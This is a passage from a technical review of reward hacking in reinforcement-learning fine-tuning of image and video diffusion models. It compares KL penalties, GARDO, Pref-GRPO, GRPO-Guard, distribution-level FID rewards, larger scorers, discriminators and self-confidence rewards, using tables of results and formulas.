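The penalty does not depend on whether the scorer is right. If a malformed image scores higher than a clean one, the optimal-policy formula implies that optimization will raise the malformed image's probability relative to the clean one's. A larger $\beta$ makes this increase smaller, but no finite $\beta$ eliminates it.

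Liu and colleagues tested the penalty by training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO on three rewards. The first used GenEval's checks of objects, counts, colours and positions. The second used optical character recognition (OCR), software that reads text in images, to measure how accurately the generator wrote a requested phrase. The third was PickScore. The last four columns of the table give held-out metrics on a separate set of prompts.

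| Reward | KL penalty | Trained score | Aesthetic | DeQA | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 | 3.33 |
| GenEval (0.63 before) | No | 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 2.94 |
| GenEval | Yes | 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 3.51 |
| OCR (0.59 before) | No | 0.93 | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 3.15 |
| OCR | Yes | 0.92 | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 3.42 |
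| PickScore (21.72 before) | No | 23.41 | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 | 3.57 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 | 3.66 |

For GenEval and OCR, the penalty preserved image quality while barely lowering the trained score, probably because these rewards don't measure realism or detail. Both good and bad images can show four dogs, and the penalty favours those that resemble the original generator's output.

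Even without the penalty, PickScore training did not lower these metrics, perhaps because they overlap with PickScore. But the images converged on a single style, and different starting noise produced nearly identical images. The penalty prevented this collapse, which the four single-image metrics could not detect. The clearest gains in quality therefore come from rule-based rewards rather than from a learned preference scorer.

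The penalty slowed training, and Liu and colleagues still saw hacking on some prompts. *iADD* (2026) also found that a KL penalty made training more resistant to hacking. However, the penalized version had lower reward at equal diversity, and lower diversity at equal reward, than the paper's own method without the penalty.

### Early stopping and human ratings

Early stopping means keeping a version of the policy from before its outputs deteriorate. In the text experiments with a gold scorer, a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. But for images, Liu and colleagues found that penalized runs eventually reached the same high reward with better quality than unpenalized ones. Early stopping can only select a version that training produced, and that version's images may already have lost detail. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* found similar hacking at similar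 rewards with and without the penalty, so the advantage may depend on the reward.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GDRO*, collected human judgments of a model stopped at two points in training. They trained FLUX with Flow-GRPO on the OCR reward and kept versions that scored 0.87 and 0.95. They compared these with FLUX before this training and with a version trained using their own method, GDRO, and stopped at 0.87. Twenty-one people each judged 20 sets of images and picked a winner for each question.

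| Generator | Text accuracy | Match with prompt | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX before training | 1.9% | 26.7% | 33.1% |
| Flow-GRPO, OCR score 0.87 | 3.8% | 16.9% | 17.9% |
| Flow-GRPO, OCR score 0.95 | 6.2% | 9.5% | 8.1% |
| GDRO, OCR score 0.87 | 5.5% | 33.1% | 33.8% |
| Tie among the trained generators | 82.6% | 13.8% | 7.1% |

People mostly saw no difference in text accuracy among the three trained generators, so much of the gain from 0.87 to 0.95 probably reflects text that was easier for the OCR software to read. The software gave only 0.50 to one image whose text was correct but slanted. Flow-GRPO learned to make the text large and straight, and in one example it turned a map into a giant banner.

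Stopping at 0.87 reduced the damage, but the images still won on quality only about half as often as those from untrained FLUX. UnifiedReward detected only part of the problem. It rated Flow-GRPO at 0.87 slightly higher than FLUX or GDRO for matching the prompt, whereas people preferred both FLUX and GDRO.

GDRO trains only on images from the original generator, which makes 16 per prompt. OCR software scores them once, and training then uses a loss related to DPO to fit the relative scores within groups of six images. Because no new images are sampled, the training data can't include exploits that the policy develops later, but training also can't discover new solutions. GDRO reached an OCR score of 0.87 in 29.6 GPU-hours, compared with 59.7 for Flow-GRPO.

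Reward hacking can still occur with GDRO if the KL weight is too low. On the OCR task, a weight of 6 raised the score quickly but damaged the images, while 12 was stable. On GenEval, 6 worked better than 12, and 4 led to collapse. Wang and colleagues suggest that rearranging objects requires a larger change than correcting text, so a weight that suits one reward may be wrong for another.

### GARDO: penalizing only suspicious images

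A constant penalty also holds back images that deserve their scores. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, apply it only to images that the trained reward rates much higher than two other scorers do. For each image, they calculate

$$U=w_{\text{reward}}-\tfrac12\left(w_{\text{aesthetic}}+w_{\text{ImageReward}}\right)$$

where each $w$ is the share of other images in the batch that the image beats on that score. An image that beats 95% of the batch on OCR but only 20% and 30% on the other two scores has $U=0.70$. If it beats 90% and 80% on those scores, $U$ is only 0.10. The penalty initially applies to the 10% of images with the highest $U$, and this share adjusts during training.

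GARDO also replaces the reference policy with the current policy once the divergence passes a threshold, or after 100 updates at most. This matters more than it may seem. If training reached the optimum between replacements and penalized every image, then after $m$ rounds the policy would be

$$\pi_m(x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{m\,r(x)/\beta}$$

Ten rounds would therefore have the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by ten. This is only a rough guide, because GARDO's actual penalty is selective and its rounds are short. But it shows that when the reference is replaced, the penalty limits the speed of training but not the total distance from the original policy.

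The third change rewards variety. GARDO measures how far each image is from its nearest neighbour in the feature space of DINOv3, a general-purpose image network, and multiplies positive advantages by that distance. An image must therefore already score above average to benefit from being unusual, whereas the bonus that DiverseGRPO adds can lift a below-average image above the average.

He et al. trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 600 steps on OCR and 2,000 on GenEval. In the table, HPSv3 is a held-out metric, and variety is the average distance between images in DINOv3's feature space.

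| Method | OCR | HPSv3 | Variety | GenEval | HPSv3 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.8 | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| GRPO | 0.93 | 8.11 | 18.2 | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| GRPO without division by the spread | 0.92 | 8.32 | 19.4 | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.9 |
| The same with a KL penalty | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.3 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.6 | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

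GARDO nearly matched unpenalized GRPO on the trained scores and lost much less on other measures. The ordinary penalty kept HPSv3 slightly higher, but its trained scores still lagged. When He and colleagues extended GARDO's OCR run to 1,400 steps, the OCR score rose to 0.96 while HPSv3 slipped to 9.51, as one would expect from a limit that slows the policy's drift without stopping it.

All the evidence comes from automatic measures. GARDO uses ImageReward and the aesthetic score to choose which images to penalize, although He and colleagues include both among the metrics they call unseen. DINOv3, the measure of variety, is also part of the training signal. HPSv3 and PickScore are more independent, and on GenEval both ended slightly below their starting values.

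The selection can also miss errors that the scorers share. If ImageReward, the aesthetic predictor and the trained scorer all overrate strong colour, a saturated image has a low $U$ and avoids the penalty. GARDO also did not always preserve variety. With DiffusionNFT as the training algorithm, variety fell from 21.8 to 14.6 with GARDO and to 11.8 without it.

### Pref-GRPO: replacing scores with win rates

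Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, attribute reward hacking to GRPO's division by the spread of scores within each group, which magnifies trivial differences into what they call an illusory advantage. When they trained FLUX on UnifiedReward, the score kept rising while the images became unnaturally dark. With HPSv2, the score also kept rising, but image quality began to collapse around step 160, with severe oversaturation. HPSv2's scores were closer together within each group, which fits their explanation.

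Pref-GRPO uses a VLM, UnifiedReward-Think, to choose the better image in every pair generated for a prompt, and rewards each image by its win rate. The invented example below shows four images with nearly equal scores and assumes that the pairwise judge ranks them in the same order as the scores.

| Score | Advantage from score | Win rate | Advantage from win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.50 | −0.85 | 0 | −1.34 |
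| 3.51 | −0.57 | 0.33 | −0.45 |
| 3.52 | −0.28 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| 3.59 | 1.70 | 1 | 1.34 |

Using win rates instead of raw scores keeps one unusually high score from dominating the update. With Pref-GRPO's eight images per prompt, the largest possible advantage is 2.65 when computed from scores and 1.53 when computed from win rates that form a consistent ranking. However, Pref-GRPO also divides the win rates by their standard deviation, so near-identical images still produce full-sized updates. For example, if one image ranked highest only because it was darker, training would still push the model towards darker images.

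Wang and colleagues tested win rates without the new judge by converting UnifiedReward's own scores into win rates, and the images darkened much less. This is good evidence that the change of objective helps. However, the next table shows that most of the gain in prompt following came from the new judge. UniGenBench is their own benchmark and uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to check images against explicit requirements.

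| Training reward | UniGenBench | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.30 | 22.42 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 | 58.77 | 22.62 | 1.34 | 6.20 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 22.88 | 1.38 | 6.31 |
| UnifiedReward win rates | 64.32 | 22.91 | 1.39 | 6.35 |
| Pref-GRPO | 69.46 | 23.02 | 1.44 | 6.52 |

The held-out scorers, PickScore, ImageReward and the aesthetic score, also did not detect the damage. All three rose under both rewards that led to hacking, so their further rise under Pref-GRPO is weak evidence of better images. The sample images support the claim about darkness more directly. The only human evaluation was a check of Gemini's judgments, which matched the human majority in 83% of 400 cases.

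GARDO tested the explanation more directly with a run that removed the division by the spread. This recovered 13% of the HPSv3 loss on OCR and 6% on GenEval, so the division was not the main cause there. It could matter more for learned preference scorers, whose scores are often closer together.

Comparing pairs makes calculating the rewards slower. With eight images per prompt, it took 7 seconds per training step instead of 3. With 16 images, it took 22 seconds instead of 5.

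### GRPO-Guard: repairing the clipping rule

GRPO's clipping rule should prevent any one update from changing the policy too much. It uses $\rho_t$, the new policy's probability of a denoising step divided by the old policy's probability of the same step. Raising $\rho_t$ above an upper limit brings no further gain if the image has a positive advantage, and neither does lowering it below a lower limit if the advantage is negative.

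Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-Guard*, found that this rule works poorly for flow models. With $\Delta\mu$ for the old mean minus the new one and $\epsilon$ for the random noise drawn at that step, the ratio is given by

$$\log\rho_t=-\frac{\|\Delta\mu\|^2}{2s_t^2}-\frac{\Delta\mu\cdot\epsilon}{s_t}$$

The second term averages zero, but the first is negative whenever the policy has changed, so the typical ratio is below 1. Suppose the limits are 0.9999 and 1.0001 and the typical ratio is 0.9998. A typical image with a negative advantage is already below the lower limit, while one with a positive advantage is three times as far from the upper limit as it would be at a ratio of 1. Training can therefore keep reinforcing high-scoring images almost unchecked, including those that the scorer overrates.

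GRPO-Guard adds the first term back and multiplies by $s_t$:

$$\log\hat\rho_t=s_t\left(\log\rho_t+\frac{\|\Delta\mu\|^2}{2s_t^2}\right)=-\Delta\mu\cdot\epsilon$$

The corrected logarithm averages zero, and its spread no longer depends directly on the noise level. Before the correction, clipping occurred too often at low-noise steps and rarely at high-noise steps. GRPO-Guard also rebalances the updates from different steps, because low-noise steps would otherwise dominate.

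With ordinary Flow-GRPO, a separate "gold" score fell continuously as the trained score rose. With GRPO-Guard, the gold score stayed stable at a comparable trained score, and training was about as fast as without a KL penalty. This supports the diagnosis, but the gold score is also an automatic measure. Clipping also limits each update but not their total, so many small updates can still move the policy far from where it started.

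The correction has no effect when the policy being updated is always the one that generated the images. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) points out that $\rho_t$ is then exactly 1. Clipping therefore never applies, and only the KL penalty restrains the policy.

### TDPO-R: biases over the course of training

In *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attributed overoptimization to two biases, one of which comes from giving every denoising step the same final score, although the steps do different work. Their method, TDPO, trains a critic network to estimate a separate reward for each step.

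The second is primacy bias, a network's tendency to rely too heavily on what it learned early in training. The researchers found signs of it in the critic's most active units, while its inactive units seemed to restrain overoptimization. TDPO-R therefore resets the active units periodically. They evaluated the method partly by checking whether training on one scorer also improved the scores from others. This test can miss reward hacking when the scorers share errors.

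GRPO has no critic to reset, and it gives every denoising step the same final reward. *Explore or Converge?* calls this shared reward the root cause of hacking in diffusion models and adjusts training to the stage of denoising. Separate rewards for each step could reduce misplaced credit, but if they come from the same scorer, they will have the same biases, such as one toward saturated images.

### Rewards for a whole batch

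A reward for a set of images can penalize a loss of variety directly. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, use the negative of FID, which measures the distance between generated and real images. FID compares the mean and spread of the two sets in a network's features. For a single feature, it reduces to

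$$(m_g-m_r)^2+(s_g-s_r)^2$$

where $m$ is the mean, $s$ the standard deviation, and the subscripts stand for generated and real images. A generator that always produces the same average-looking image gets the mean right but has no spread, so the second term is large.

FID normally requires about 50,000 images and gives one number for all of them. Li and colleagues keep a set of 5,000 generated images, replace 50 of them with new ones from the same classes, and use the recalculated FID as the reward for the 50 new images. They regenerate the full set every 10 steps so that it reflects recent changes in the policy.

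Training SiT, a generator that takes an object class instead of a written prompt, with FID as the reward lowered its FID from 8.30 to 5.77 (lower is better). Training the same generator on ImageReward, which scores one image at a time, raised FID to 34.26, and the images became alike and developed rainbow patterns. The comparison favours the FID reward, since FID is also the main measure of success. But training on FID also lowered a similar distance based on another network, DINOv2, from 230 to 165.

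These experiments used ImageReward only as the single-image baseline and did not test batch-level rewards with a learned preference scorer, so they do not show whether a batch-level reward can restrain a policy trained on human preferences. FID also requires real images of the desired kind, which may not exist for an imaginative prompt. *Learning to Generate in the Right Order* (2026) extends the idea by rewarding each image for its estimated effect on FID, so the same image can earn a different reward as the generator changes.

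### Evidence and costs compared

GDRO has the most direct support from human ratings. The evidence for the other limits comes mainly from automatic measures and sample images.

| Limit | Main evidence of image quality | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty in Flow-GRPO | Other scorers | Slower training |
| GDRO | Ratings by 21 people | No exploration beyond the initial images |
| GARDO | Other scorers, two of which also control the penalty | Two extra scorers and an image network |
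| Pref-GRPO | A VLM judge, other scorers and sample images | More than twice the time to calculate rewards |
| GRPO-Guard | An automatic gold score | Little loss of speed |
| FID reward | FID and a related distance | A suitable set of real images |

A counting experiment by He and colleagues shows how much a constant penalty can hold back real improvement. They trained generators on prompts for one to nine objects, then tested them on the same task and on prompts for ten objects. After 2,000 steps, GRPO with a KL weight of 0.04 counted correctly 41% of the time on the trained task and 9% of the time with ten objects. Without a penalty, the rates were 77% and 28%, and with GARDO they were 77% and 38%. The penalized generator might have caught up with more training, as Liu and colleagues' did on GenEval, but a developer with a fixed training budget would have ended up with a much less accurate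 generator.

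## Changes to the scorer

Limiting optimization leaves the scorer's errors in place, but developers can also try to reduce those errors, most directly by making the scorer larger. For text, larger reward models allowed more optimization before true quality fell. Wu and colleagues tested scorer size for images and video with RewardDance, which uses a VLM's probability of answering "yes" when asked whether one image is better than another.

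### Larger scorers

The VLM also gets an instruction that lists what to compare, such as whether the requested objects are present and whether any written text is correct. One of the two images is a reference, and the other gets the score. The original generator produces up to 16 images per prompt, and the scorer compares them in pairs and keeps the winners as references. ReFL then trains the generator on the score's gradient.

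For 240 prompts, Wu and colleagues had people check whether the trained generators' images showed the key elements described. The last two columns of the table give the scores out of 100 for FLUX and ByteDance's Seedream 3.0.

| Scorer size | Scorer accuracy on public preference data | FLUX | Seedream 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | – | 67.0 | 74.1 |
| 1B | 69.1% | 70.7 | 74.9 |
| 2B | 69.6% | 72.4 | 75.3 |
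| 4B | 71.9% | 72.2 | 79.5 |
| 8B | 71.9% | 73.0 | 81.6 |
| 26B | 80.9% | 73.6 | 84.8 |

Larger scorers led to images that matched their prompts better, especially for Seedream. Video showed the same trend. When people compared text-to-video clips from before and after training, they preferred the trained generator over the original by a margin of 28 percentage points with the 1B scorer and 49 with the 26B scorer.

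The scorer's size mattered more than the yes-or-no format. An 8B scorer with an ordinary numerical output brought Seedream to 80.7. Using the probability of "yes" instead raised this to 81.0, and adding the reference image raised it to 81.6. Training the scorer to explain its judgments helped more, bringing the result to 83.6.

### What the variance of scores measures

Wu and colleagues also write that RewardDance resolves reward hacking, citing the variance of the scores during training. The scores became nearly uniform with the 1B and 2B scorers but stayed spread out with the 26B scorer. Wu and colleagues interpret the nearly uniform scores as the generator collapsing onto a few high-scoring outputs.

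The optimal-policy formula shows what this variance means for a single prompt. Writing $\eta$ for $1/\beta$, the strength of optimization, and differentiating the average score and the average true reward gives

$$\frac{d}{d\eta}\,\mathbb{E}[r]=\text{Var}(r),\qquad \frac{d}{d\eta}\,\mathbb{E}[r^{*}]=\text{Cov}(r,r^{*})$$

The average score rises faster when scores vary more, so even an accurate scorer can train a policy slowly if its scores barely vary. But true quality rises only if the higher-scoring outputs are also better. If the covariance between score and true quality is negative, a scorer with high variance can lower quality quickly.

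Uniform scores can also be a sign of success. Suppose one generator satisfies every prompt and always scores 0.9. Another scores 0.9 on half of its prompts by exploiting the scorer, and 0.3 on the rest, where it fails. The standard deviation is 0 for the first and 0.3 for the second, so the second would look more resistant to hacking. Comparing variances across scorers is also unreliable because each scorer spreads its probabilities differently.

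The human ratings are better evidence, but they measure only how well images match the prompt, so garish colours, a malformed hand or a single repeated style might not lower them. They also cover only finished generators, so they don't show whether quality peaked earlier in training. The results support using larger scorers, but they don't show that size prevents hacking.

Another option is to build the scorer from a diffusion model. *DRM* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) turned most of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium into a scorer that can rate an image at any stage of denoising. On one set of human choices, its accuracy was 74.0% for clean images and 65.1% for very noisy ones. Training a generator on DRM raised the generator's ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv3 scores. However, DRM was trained on much of the same preference data as those three scorers, so the higher scores are weak evidence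 that a generator can't exploit DRM.

### Combining scorers

Averaging several scorers reduces error only to the extent that their errors differ. If each of $k$ scorers has an error with standard deviation $s$, and the errors of any two have correlation $\rho$, the error of their average has standard deviation

$$s\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}}$$

Averaging four scorers with independent errors halves the error. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging four reduces the error by only 21%, and adding more scorers can never reduce it by more than 29%. Optimization shrinks the benefit further because it favours outputs that several scorers overrate.

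Taking the lowest score from several scorers is stricter, since an output then needs a high score from all of them. This still fails when every scorer misses the same fault, and it can penalize a good output that only one scorer underrates.

One of the image pairs from Hong and colleagues shows both methods failing. The prompt was "rubber sole shoes and a wooden chair".

| Scorer | Clean image | Defective image |
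|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.329 | 0.336 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| ORM | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| ArtifactReward | 0.755 | 0.269 |

The average and the minimum of the first three scores are both higher for the defective image. Adding ArtifactReward reverses both results, because it detects the fault that the others miss. In training, too, neither the single rewards nor the combination of HPS and Grounding DINO meaningfully raised the ArtifactReward score. Similarly, combining VideoAlign with HPSv3 did not keep Choi and colleagues' videos moving, but adding a direct measure of motion did.

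### Updating the scorer during training

*SHIFT* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines two motion scorers and keeps training them as the generator changes. It uses Stable Video Diffusion, which animates a still image and tends to lose motion under ordinary fine-tuning.

The first scorer starts from a formula. If $I$ is a pixel's brightness and $\mathbf u$ is the motion that an optical-flow network estimates there, then

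$$\delta=\frac{\partial I}{\partial t}+\mathbf u\cdot\nabla I$$

is the change in brightness that the motion does not explain. Ye and colleagues found that minimizing $\delta$ directly made videos blurry and static. A frozen clip is an easy solution, since nothing changes and nothing moves. They therefore trained a network to distinguish maps of $\delta$ from real videos and generated ones. The second scorer makes the same distinction using the paths of randomly chosen points through the whole clip.

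Such a network is called a discriminator, and its raw output is the reward. As in VICE for robots, updating the discriminator soon removes the reward for a fault that becomes common in generated videos but stays rare in real ones.

The generator also trains on real videos so that it doesn't drift. Ye and colleagues found that this worked better when both parts of the training used the same noise level. In the table, FVD is the video counterpart of FID, and lower is better.

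| Version | Appearance | Motion | VBench overall | FVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 83.68 | 85.89 | 84.41 | 395.87 |
| First scorer, fixed | 81.62 | 91.01 | 84.75 | 502.60 |
| First scorer, fixed, same noise level | 82.53 | 87.18 | 84.08 | 472.20 |
| First scorer, updated, same noise level | 83.06 | 87.28 | 84.47 | 451.20 |
| Both scorers, fixed, same noise level | 82.48 | 89.31 | 84.76 | 460.00 |
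| Both scorers, updated, same noise level | 83.63 | 86.98 | 84.75 | 401.76 |

The updates lowered FVD by 21 points with one scorer and by 58 with both. The second scorer also helped without the updates, raising dynamic degree from 68.54 to 75.93 when Ye and colleagues added it. Flickering texture can satisfy a scorer that compares neighbouring frames, but it does not move points realistically across a whole clip.

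The final generator gained only 1.1 points in motion, compared with 5.1 for the version with the worst FVD, and its FVD was still slightly worse than before training. The updates therefore prevented damage more than they improved the videos. VBench's overall score was 84.75 for both the most damaged version and the final one, so a developer could not have detected the damage from that score. FVD is also an incomplete measure of quality because it mainly reflects the look of individual frames, as Ye and colleagues point out.

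### Imitating expert images

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FAIL*, use a discriminator without any human preference data. Their expert examples are 13,000 images from Google's Nano Banana Pro, one per prompt. FLUX first learns to copy these images. After that, a discriminator $D$ learns to tell them from FLUX's own images while FLUX learns to fool it:

$$\min_\theta\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\left[\log D(x)\right]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[\log(1-D(x))\right]$$

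For comparison, Ma and colleagues trained a scorer on expert and generated images, froze it, and trained FLUX on its gradient.

| Method | Steps | UniGenBench | DPG-Bench | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying expert images only | – | 58.22 | 80.34 | 9.28 |
| Fixed scorer, gradient | 50 | 59.76 | 81.65 | 10.18 |
| Fixed scorer, gradient | 400 | 57.97 | 80.35 | 8.90 |
| FAIL, gradient | 400 | 62.17 | 84.14 | 10.82 |
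| FAIL, gradient | 800 | 63.38 | 84.55 | 11.17 |
| FAIL, policy gradient | 400 | 64.75 | 84.59 | 11.41 |

With the fixed scorer, the trained score kept rising, but all three other measures fell between steps 50 and 400. With FAIL, they improved well past that point, which is good evidence for updating the scorer. However, the measures are all automatic. Some training prompts also came from UniGenBench's training set and HPSv3's dataset, so familiar kinds of prompt may account for part of the gain.

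A policy can exploit a discriminator too. The policy-gradient version of FAIL collapsed after about 450 steps, although its discriminator was still learning. The version trained through the discriminator's gradient was still improving at step 2,000, which suggests that training through the gradient is not always easier to hack.

The gradient version depended more on the choice of discriminator. It scored 62.70 on UniGenBench with a discriminator based on FLUX, but 60.65 with one based on DINOv3, which does not see the prompt. Ma and colleagues attribute the lower score to the missing prompt and the smaller network, whose gradients they consider easier to exploit. The missing prompt is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the policy-gradient version scored higher with DINOv3 (64.23) than with FLUX (63.33).

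Even a perfect discriminator rewards resemblance to the examples, including their faults. If the expert images all have a glossy finish, the policy learns to produce that finish too. Updating the scorer also helps only if it can still distinguish the examples from the policy's outputs. In CoRe's video experiments, a refitted scorer could barely distinguish them, and the videos still lost their motion.

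Ma and colleagues also combined FAIL with HPSv3. Training on HPSv3's gradient alone gave 58.50 on UniGenBench, slightly above the 58.22 from copying alone but below FAIL's 62.17. They call this a significant degradation, though it is one only relative to FAIL. Adding the discriminator raised the UniGenBench result to 60.88 and the HPSv3 score from 12.21 to 12.94.

### Checking the answer to a maze

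Some tasks don't need a learned judgment of quality. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Wan-R1*, trained a video generator to solve mazes by showing a ball or other marker moving from the start to the goal. Software tracks the marker and compares its path with the known solution. The reward is

$$R=0.3\,R_{\text{exact}}+0.5\,R_{\text{prefix}}+0.2\,R_{\text{maze}}$$

$R_{\text{exact}}$ is 1 if every step is correct and 0 otherwise. $R_{\text{prefix}}$ is the share of the path completed before the first mistake, and $R_{\text{maze}}$ is the share of background pixels that stay nearly unchanged. If a video's first mistake is on the seventh of ten steps and 95% of its background pixels stay nearly unchanged, its score is $0.5\times0.6+0.2\times0.95=0.49$.

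After learning from demonstrations, the generator solved 33.3% of regular mazes exactly. Training on the path reward raised this to 61.1%, while training on Qwen2.5-VL's scores instead lowered it to 11.1%. The VLM rewarded smooth, purposeful movement along wrong paths, and it gave one visibly glitchy video a perfect score and described it as free of glitches. The path reward also raised exact solutions on 3D mazes from 65.3% to 94.4%, but lowered them on irregular mazes from 56.9% to 47.9%.

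The scorer includes a background term because a generator can make a wrong path look right by removing walls in later frames. This term may be too weak. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, exact solutions rose from 4.2% to 30.6%, but the share of the maze that stayed intact fell from 94.1% to 73.0%. A drop of that size lowers the reward by only 0.04, while an exact solution adds 0.3. Liu and colleagues don't explain the drop, but these weights would let a generator increase its reward by altering the maze to get a correct path.

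This kind of reward works only for tasks with a known answer, and the generator has to succeed sometimes before training begins. Without demonstrations, the generator solved none of the regular mazes exactly. For robot navigation, Liu and colleagues had reference videos but no list of correct steps, so they rewarded similarity between the frames' feature vectors. A learned image encoder produces those vectors, so this reward can have the same errors as other learned scorers.

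### The generator's own confidence

Kim and Cho (2026), in *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Intrinsic Self-Confidence Rewards*, avoid an outside scorer altogether. Their method, SOLACE, adds noise to the latent of a finished image and asks the generator to identify the noise:

$$z_t=(1-t)\,z_0+t\,\epsilon,\qquad r=-\log\left(\|\hat\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon\|^2+\delta\right)$$

Here $\hat\epsilon_\theta$ is the generator's estimate of the noise $\epsilon$, and $\delta$ is a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite. SOLACE averages the squared error over eight noise samples and the reward over several noise levels. The idea is that a generator trained on many real images should remove noise more accurately from realistic images that match the prompt.

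On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, SOLACE raised the GenEval score from 0.65 to 0.71 and text accuracy from 0.61 to 0.67. PickScore barely changed, rising from 22.34 to 22.41. Participants in a 40-person study preferred SOLACE's images for both appeal and match with the prompt.

Kim and Cho also applied SOLACE to a generator that had already been trained with PickScore as the reward. GenEval had fallen to 0.54 during that training, and SOLACE raised it to 0.77, well above its level before the PickScore training. But PickScore dropped from 23.50 to 22.73, which undid about two thirds of the earlier gain.

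The generator can exploit SOLACE's reward by always producing the same blank latent, which it can subtract from $z_t$ to recover the noise exactly. Kim and Cho saw training collapse to blank or textureless images, and a KL penalty alone did not prevent it. So they train only on the last 60% of the denoising steps and use guidance when generating the samples. SOLACE works with any prompt, but developers can't direct it towards a particular goal, such as a style people prefer.

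### Which errors disappear

The maze reward comes closest to removing errors because it compares the result with a known answer. A smooth but wrong path cannot earn the reward for an exact solution unless the tracking fails. The re-rendered robot reward also removes a specific error, by keeping the wrong object's movement out of the scorer's input. In both cases, training can still change anything the reward does not measure.

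Combining scorers removes an error only if one of them detects it and has enough weight in the combined score. Larger scorers probably make fewer errors, but nobody has shown which errors remain under strong optimization. Adversarial updates remove exploits that the discriminator can recognize, but they also change the generator's goal to resembling a set of examples. SOLACE mostly replaces the biases of a preference scorer with a bias toward images that are easy to denoise.
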